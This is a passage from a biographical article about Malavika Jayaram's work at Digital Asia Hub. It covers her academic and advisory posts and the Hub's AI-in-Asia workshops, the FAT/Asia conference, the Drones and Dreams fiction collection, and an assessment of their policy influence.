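The Hub also published *The Next Digital Decade* with the Konrad Adenauer Foundation (KAS), a German political foundation, in 2022. Its two volumes of case studies cover the internet's effects in Asia and the region's response to digital change. Its authors met in Singapore that May, at the Hub's first in-person international event in more than two years. In December the Hub took academics, artists and futurists to Bangkok for a three-day event on the future of work and play, with short talks, storytelling and Lego.

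Digital Asia Hub partnered with Ranking Digital Rights, a project that scores technology companies on their commitments to human rights, to assess selected companies in East and South-East Asia. The Hub reasoned that businesses that run much of the public sphere should be accountable for how their business models affect people's rights.

Digital Asia Hub's *A Year in Review* (2022) lists nine people who joined that year, seven for particular projects and two for the core team. The Hub seems to have kept a small permanent staff and hired collaborators as projects required. In July 2023 it organised the 20th Chinese Internet Research Conference, on the influence of the Chinese internet in the Global South, with Chiang Mai University in Thailand as local host.

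### Teaching and advisory posts

Jayaram taught at two universities while she ran the Hub. When she took the job, she was adjunct faculty at Northwestern University's law school in Chicago, where she had earned her master's degree. She taught on a new Master of Science in Law, which connects science and engineering with law. Her Hub biography from about 2018 describes this teaching in the past tense.

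Her post in Singapore was more substantial. Singapore Management University (SMU) appointed her Assistant Professor of Law (Practice) in 2019, according to SMU School of Law's *Embracing Change in an Evolving World* (2019). SMU's practice track is separate from its tenure track. The school's report for 2018 does not list her among that year's four new faculty, which supports the 2019 date. She had already helped the school organise a workshop in September 2018.

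She spoke at two of the school's events in 2019, a panel in March and a conference in December. Yong Pung How School of Law's *Shaping the Future of Law* (2020), whose staff figures run to the end of that year, still listed her as faculty. Her current Harvard profile says she "was" on the faculty, so she has since left, but it is unclear in which year.

She has also been a faculty associate of the Berkman Klein Center since 2017, a research-centre affiliation that does not make her a Harvard professor.

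By about 2018 she held many advisory roles. She was on the advisory boards of EPIC and Mozilla's technology policy fellowship, and was an associate fellow of Chatham House, the London foreign affairs institute. She also advised the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, on its "Going Digital" project, and belonged to a World Economic Forum council on human rights and technology for 2018–19. These posts show that international bodies wanted her as an adviser, but not how much advice she gave or whether anyone followed it. Her latest Harvard profile doesn't mention EPIC, so that role may have ended.

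The profile lists Jayaram as a member of the international advisory board of ADM+S, an Australian research centre on automated decision-making. The centre's director, Julian Thomas, sits on the Hub's steering committee, so the two leaders advise each other's organisations. Such arrangements are common in a small field, but they mean some of her appointments reflect existing relationships as well as reputation.

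### Her position in 2025 and 2026

The latest dated evidence of Jayaram's position is CPDP's *Shared Futures Competing Visions* (May 2026), the programme of an annual Brussels conference on computers, privacy and data protection. It lists her on the extended programming committee and gives Digital Asia Hub as her affiliation. Her Harvard profile, which was updated after the events of 2025, still describes her as the Hub's executive director. She had therefore led the Hub for about ten years.

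There is less evidence of what the Hub itself was doing. The newest item on its home page is an account of the July 2023 conference, and the most recent Hub project in her Harvard profile, Platform Futures, ended the same year. The Hub may have kept working without updating its website, but its activities in 2025 and 2026 are undocumented. The evidence for those years shows only that she still held the title.

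## Bringing Asian perspectives into the debate on artificial intelligence

Artificial intelligence (AI) was the first large subject Jayaram took up at the Hub. Between November 2016 and January 2019 she ran three workshops, a research conference, a fiction-writing weekend and some smaller events on it. She complained throughout that people were discussing AI in Asia through Western stories and in borrowed terms, although the region's histories, institutions and risks were different.

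### Borrowed stories

In December 2017 Jayaram chaired a session on AI in Geneva at the Internet Governance Forum, an annual United Nations meeting. In the live transcript, *Artificial Intelligence in Asia* (Internet Governance Forum, 2017), which has some gaps, she said that she and her colleagues had grown bored of "really old science fiction dystopias" and that many of these made little sense in Asia. She also thought that engineers dominated the discussion there, with policymakers second and the humanities far behind. In her written report of the session, also titled *Artificial Intelligence in Asia*, Jayaram (2017) called for more local narratives.

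Her favourite example was a photograph of a priest conducting a funeral for robot dogs. After Sony stopped supporting its Aibo pets in 2014, some owners were so upset that they sought counselling. They were mourning a companion, whereas familiar stories present robots as servants or threats. A keynote speaker at her Seoul workshop had said that people in the region had long lived with other intelligences, such as spirits and gods with personalities, so a machine with a personality did not seem alien.

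At the Tokyo workshop, a Japanese participant said that people there were comfortable with domestic robots because they did not want immigrants. Jayaram called this a "Eureka moment". The remark suggests that people's liking for robots can come as much from distrust of foreigners as from traditional beliefs about spirits.

Stories from the region can mislead too. Jayaram told the Geneva audience that people in Hong Kong and Japan were not having children, largely because companion robots had removed the need for sex. Birth rates in both places fell decades before such robots existed. She may have been joking, but Digital Watch's *Artificial Intelligence in Asia* (2017), a short report on the session, repeated the claim without comment.

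In *The Geographic Opportunities and Challenges of AI*, a January 2017 video for Harvard, Jayaram also complained that many people in Asia and elsewhere used "big data", "analytics" and "artificial intelligence" as synonyms, although they mean different things. A payroll program that pays the same salaries every month, for example, is automated but doesn't learn from data. A government that confuses automation with artificial intelligence may regulate the payroll program and overlook the software that ranks job applicants.

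In the same video she mocked the choice between AI that solves every problem and "robot armies" that kill everyone. Urs Gasser, the Hub's chairman, similarly said in The Harvard Crimson's *Get Smart* that his Harvard centre focused less on the long-term risks of human-like AI than on systems already affecting people. This is a reasonable focus for a small think tank. But a fear is not mistaken just because it originated in the West, and Jayaram did not address the technical arguments that advanced AI could escape human control.

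### Hong Kong, Seoul and Tokyo

The AI in Asia series aimed to build expertise in the region, find new talent and identify questions for legal and policy research, according to *AI for Social Good*, a project page on a Harvard blog. The series opened on 21 November 2016 at the University of Hong Kong with scholars, policymakers, investors, technologists and artists. In *Encounters with Other Intelligences*, Watson (2016) described the opening exercise, which she ran with Tim Maly. Participants wrote the name of a smart device on one card and a character from childhood or folklore on another, then imagined the device with that character's personality.

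The most concrete case came from Myanmar, where Rahul Batra worked on machine learning for the Burmese language. Hate speech on Facebook was spreading there along with violence against Rohingya Muslims. Watson thought such cases were early signs of wider problems that machine learning was arguably both causing and helping to solve. She also reported that engineers often could not explain why their systems produced a given result, and that differences of culture and language limited how widely one set of ethical rules could apply. Jayaram later said that the participants did not even share a vocabulary for the subject.

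The evening included an art show, with one exhibit about a Hong Kong campaign that used DNA from litter to reconstruct the faces of the people who dropped it. A computer science professor had asked why a conference needed art, but afterwards he told Jayaram that everything except the art had been familiar to him that day.

The Seoul workshop, on 16 December, dealt with ethics, law, safety and transparency. The Hub's partners included Korea University and the research institute of South Korea's Supreme Court, according to Open Net Korea's *AI in Asia* (2016). The safety session covered topics as varied as online game chats and robots at the Tokyo Olympics. Sung-Bae Cho of Yonsei University called his talk "Safety of AI or AI for Safety". K.S. Park, a law professor who co-hosted the workshop, later explained Cho's point that too many people asked whether AI was safe when it could make other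 things safer. Park worried that this optimism reflected Asian governments' habit of valuing technology more for growth than for social equality.

The next event, "AI for Social Good", took place at Waseda University in Tokyo on 6–7 March 2017. The speakers listed by Digital Asia Hub (2017) included an official of Japan's communications ministry, the roboticist Hiroshi Ishiguro, and staff of Sony, Google and the telecoms company NTT. On the second day, participants worked through *Ethically Aligned Design*, a document on AI ethics from the engineering body IEEE. According to the IAPP, Jayaram served on the executive committee of the IEEE's AI ethics initiative.

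She recalled that participants across the series suggested so many hopeful uses, from diagnosing crop disease to caring for the old, that the organisers almost had to remind them to worry about privacy. The participants assumed that a lawyer or philosopher would deal with it later. She disliked the phrase "beneficial AI" because it implied that other AI was evil, though the same objection applies to the title of her own Tokyo event.

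Western institutions were still prominent. In the Tokyo session on health, for example, three of the four presentations came from Google in California, Harvard and Oxford. Google's Asia-Pacific office supported the whole series, while universities, public institutes and companies backed individual events. Digital Asia Hub thanked these supporters without saying how much they gave, and some of the help may have been in kind. Google also had a non-voting seat on the Hub's steering committee and supplied speakers in Seoul, Tokyo and Geneva. There is no sign that it dictated any conclusions, but the series was meant to encourage criticism and regularly gave its main corporate backer a platform.

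### The white paper

The Hub promised to publish a white paper on AI in Asia after the three workshops. Nine months after the Tokyo workshop, Jayaram told the Geneva audience that a report was still to come, along with case studies, essays on non-Western futures and a "cookbook" of recipes for good AI policy.

The white paper apparently never appeared. The menu in Digital Asia Hub's *Publications* (2018) lists four titles, and the only one from the AI work is a collection of fiction, which partly fulfils the plan for essays on the future. The Hub also produced some shorter documents with Harvard, including Berkman Klein Center's *Global AI Dialogue Series* (2018), which summarises a later Hong Kong workshop on measuring AI's effects and building trust. The series was supposed to find out how the region differed, but without a full report, outsiders have to rely on programmes, a participant's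 essay and Jayaram's recollections.

### FAT/Asia

On 11–12 January 2019, the Hub held FAT/Asia at the University of Hong Kong. FAT stands for fairness, accountability and transparency, which are standards for judging automated decisions. For example, when a bank uses software to decide who gets a loan, the decision is fair if the software treats different groups equally. It is accountable if someone must answer for a wrongful refusal and correct it, and transparent if the applicant or a regulator can find out how the software made the decision.

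Equal treatment can mean several incompatible things. Suppose 100 people from each of two districts apply for loans, and 60 from the first but only 30 from the second would repay. If the bank could identify those borrowers perfectly and lent only to them, its approval rates would be 60% and 30%. If it instead approved 45 people from each district, the rates would be equal, but it would turn away at least 15 good borrowers in the first and make at least 15 bad loans in the second. Jayaram told the Geneva session that a Princeton professor had pointed to 21 definitions of fairness and said that no programmer could work with them all. She added that lawyers were used to such variety.

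Vidushi Marda, an Indian lawyer who spoke in Geneva and again at FAT/Asia, doubted that transparency would achieve much by itself. A machine-learning system derives its rules from data, so publishing the code without the data reveals little. Citizens can also demand explanations more easily from a government than from a company. She wanted developers to make systems open to scrutiny from the start, with the strictest standards for uses such as court decisions.

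Some of the Asian papers addressed problems that Western research on race and sex would not reveal. According to Digital Asia Hub's *FAT/Asia Program* (2018), Noopur Raval spoke on caste as a category in data. An Indian lender that deletes caste from its files may still discriminate by it, because a surname or village often indicates caste. Recording caste would let an auditor check for this, but would create a list that someone could misuse. Jayaram had described the same dilemma in 2013 about the transgender category on Aadhaar forms.

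Sneha Jha wrote about languages with too little digital text for software to learn from, which can mean that a content filter works well in English but misses threats in Burmese. Two CIS researchers examined whether courts could scrutinise sentiment analysis, software that infers opinions or emotions from text, when police use it in investigations. Other papers covered AI policy in India, Japan and Shanghai.

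The conference was less regional than the Hub suggested. In *FAT/Asia 2019* (2019), Digital Asia Hub promised an "exclusive focus" on work from the region, but one paper mapped electricity grids in Nigeria and Zambia as well as Pakistan, and a largely American team wrote another. The conference's funders were the Konrad Adenauer Foundation and the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative, an American philanthropic fund run by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center and the MIT Media Lab.

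### Drones and Dreams

The conference ended with the launch of *Drones and Dreams*, a collection of stories that workshop participants had written in Singapore over one weekend in December 2018. Jayaram invited Amy Johnson, a linguistic anthropologist and fiction writer, to design the workshop and edit the book, and wrote the foreword herself. According to Digital Asia Hub's *Apply Now* (2018), applicants did not have to be writers or AI specialists. Participants wrote from prompts, alone and in groups, and finished by writing new prompts for readers.

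In her introduction to Digital Asia Hub's *Drones and Dreams*, Johnson gave the reasons for using fiction. She wrote that Western utopias and moral panics dominated talk about AI, that anyone can imagine a future without the expertise a policy paper requires, and that a tight deadline discourages hesitation. Jayaram had complained about the stories people told about AI, so it made sense for her to commission different ones.

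The book contains 15 stories, a poem called "Biometric Surrender" and a comic, according to Big Sky Library's *Drones & Dreams*. Its inventions include people in limbo as "pre-citizens", autonomous vehicles that work on Vedic principles and a cryptocurrency for the dead. A story about a pre-citizen can show what it would be like to depend on an official system that does not recognise you, which a list of principles rarely does, but not how many people face that problem or which law would help. The book is in English, so it did little about the language barrier that the Hong Kong workshop had identified.

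### Is there an Asian perspective?

In the 2017 video, Jayaram said Asia was "not a monolithic thing". She expected South Korea, Japan, Hong Kong and Singapore to cope better with AI than poorer economies, which she thought did not understand what was about to hit them. On her panel in Geneva, Danit Gal of Peking University warned against reducing AI to an arms race between America and China, and Jac sm Kee, a Malaysian activist, joked that China was "white Asia".

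Later evidence supports them. UNDP's *AI for productivity and empowerment in agriculture, health, education and transport* (2025) stresses the region's "enormous diversity" of economies and institutions. Indonesia, Thailand, Singapore and Vietnam each have a national AI strategy, according to OECD's *A dynamic dialogue with Southeast Asia*, although the regional bloc ASEAN has published a common guide.

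Her examples are therefore more convincing as Japanese, Burmese or Indian cases than as Asian ones. The Tokyo participant's explanation for liking robots would make little sense in Hong Kong, where many families employ migrant domestic workers. The category "Asia" was useful mainly as a reason to bring people from these places together.

### Local context and weaker rights

Governments can excuse weaker protection by claiming that Western ideas do not fit their countries. Jayaram had attacked this argument when defenders of Aadhaar treated privacy as a foreign luxury. Yet in Geneva, Marda said that Indians saw inclusion in a government database as a sign of power, and that many worried more about being left out than about misuse. Jayaram listed this among the session's key issues.

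The two positions are compatible. A labourer may badly want the state to count her and still suffer if it leaks her records. Jayaram similarly said in the session that people lose if they are missing from the data and may lose again if their data reinforces existing disadvantages. She added that consent was especially weak when devices gathered data from their surroundings, because nobody had a chance to refuse.

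When a participant from Pakistan offered his country as a site for AI pilot projects, Jayaram supported the idea of pilots and said biometric schemes would have benefited from them. But she warned that organisations often ran pilots in "low rights" countries because no data protection law prevented them, and she wanted legal reform to accompany any pilot. Her report also recorded Kee's complaint that people often talked about economic development to avoid talking about human rights. This suggests that Jayaram wanted local context to change which dangers people looked for, without lowering the protection they received.

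### Did the meetings change policy?

There is no evidence that they did. *Ethics and governance of AI evaluation report* (Etulain, Barry and Horváth, 2022) assessed the American fund behind FAT/Asia and the fiction workshop. It found that about a quarter of the fund's 39 grantees could link their work to specific changes in policy or practice. The changes in national and local government were all in North America, and the report credited none to the Hub.

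The comparison is a little unfair. The Hub received $100,000 of the roughly $23 million awarded and was one of two grantees in Asia. The American Civil Liberties Union's Massachusetts branch, which helped win local bans on face surveillance, received five times as much and was campaigning for particular laws. The evaluators also relied heavily on what grantees reported, so they could have missed less visible influence.

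In a December 2021 interview, Jayaram made a more modest claim. She said that the Hub had found nobody else studying trends across the region when it started, and that people valued it for collating their work and connecting them with other organisations. The record supports what she said about connections, but the missing white paper is evidence against what she said about collation.

### Since 2023

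Jayaram still speaks about AI, but little of what she says is in print. On 16 November 2023 she took part in a keynote conversation on the past and future of automation at a symposium in Melbourne, according to the Australian Academy of the Humanities' *Between Humans & Machines* (2023). The Academy put recordings of the symposium online, apparently without a transcript. She also spoke in the opening session of the IAPP's Asia Privacy Forum that year.

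Jayaram has no known published statements from 2023 to 2026 on generative AI, AI safety or AI regulation. Her documented views on AI date mostly from 2016 to 2019, before ChatGPT, so any account of her views on current systems or the laws now meant to govern them would be a guess.
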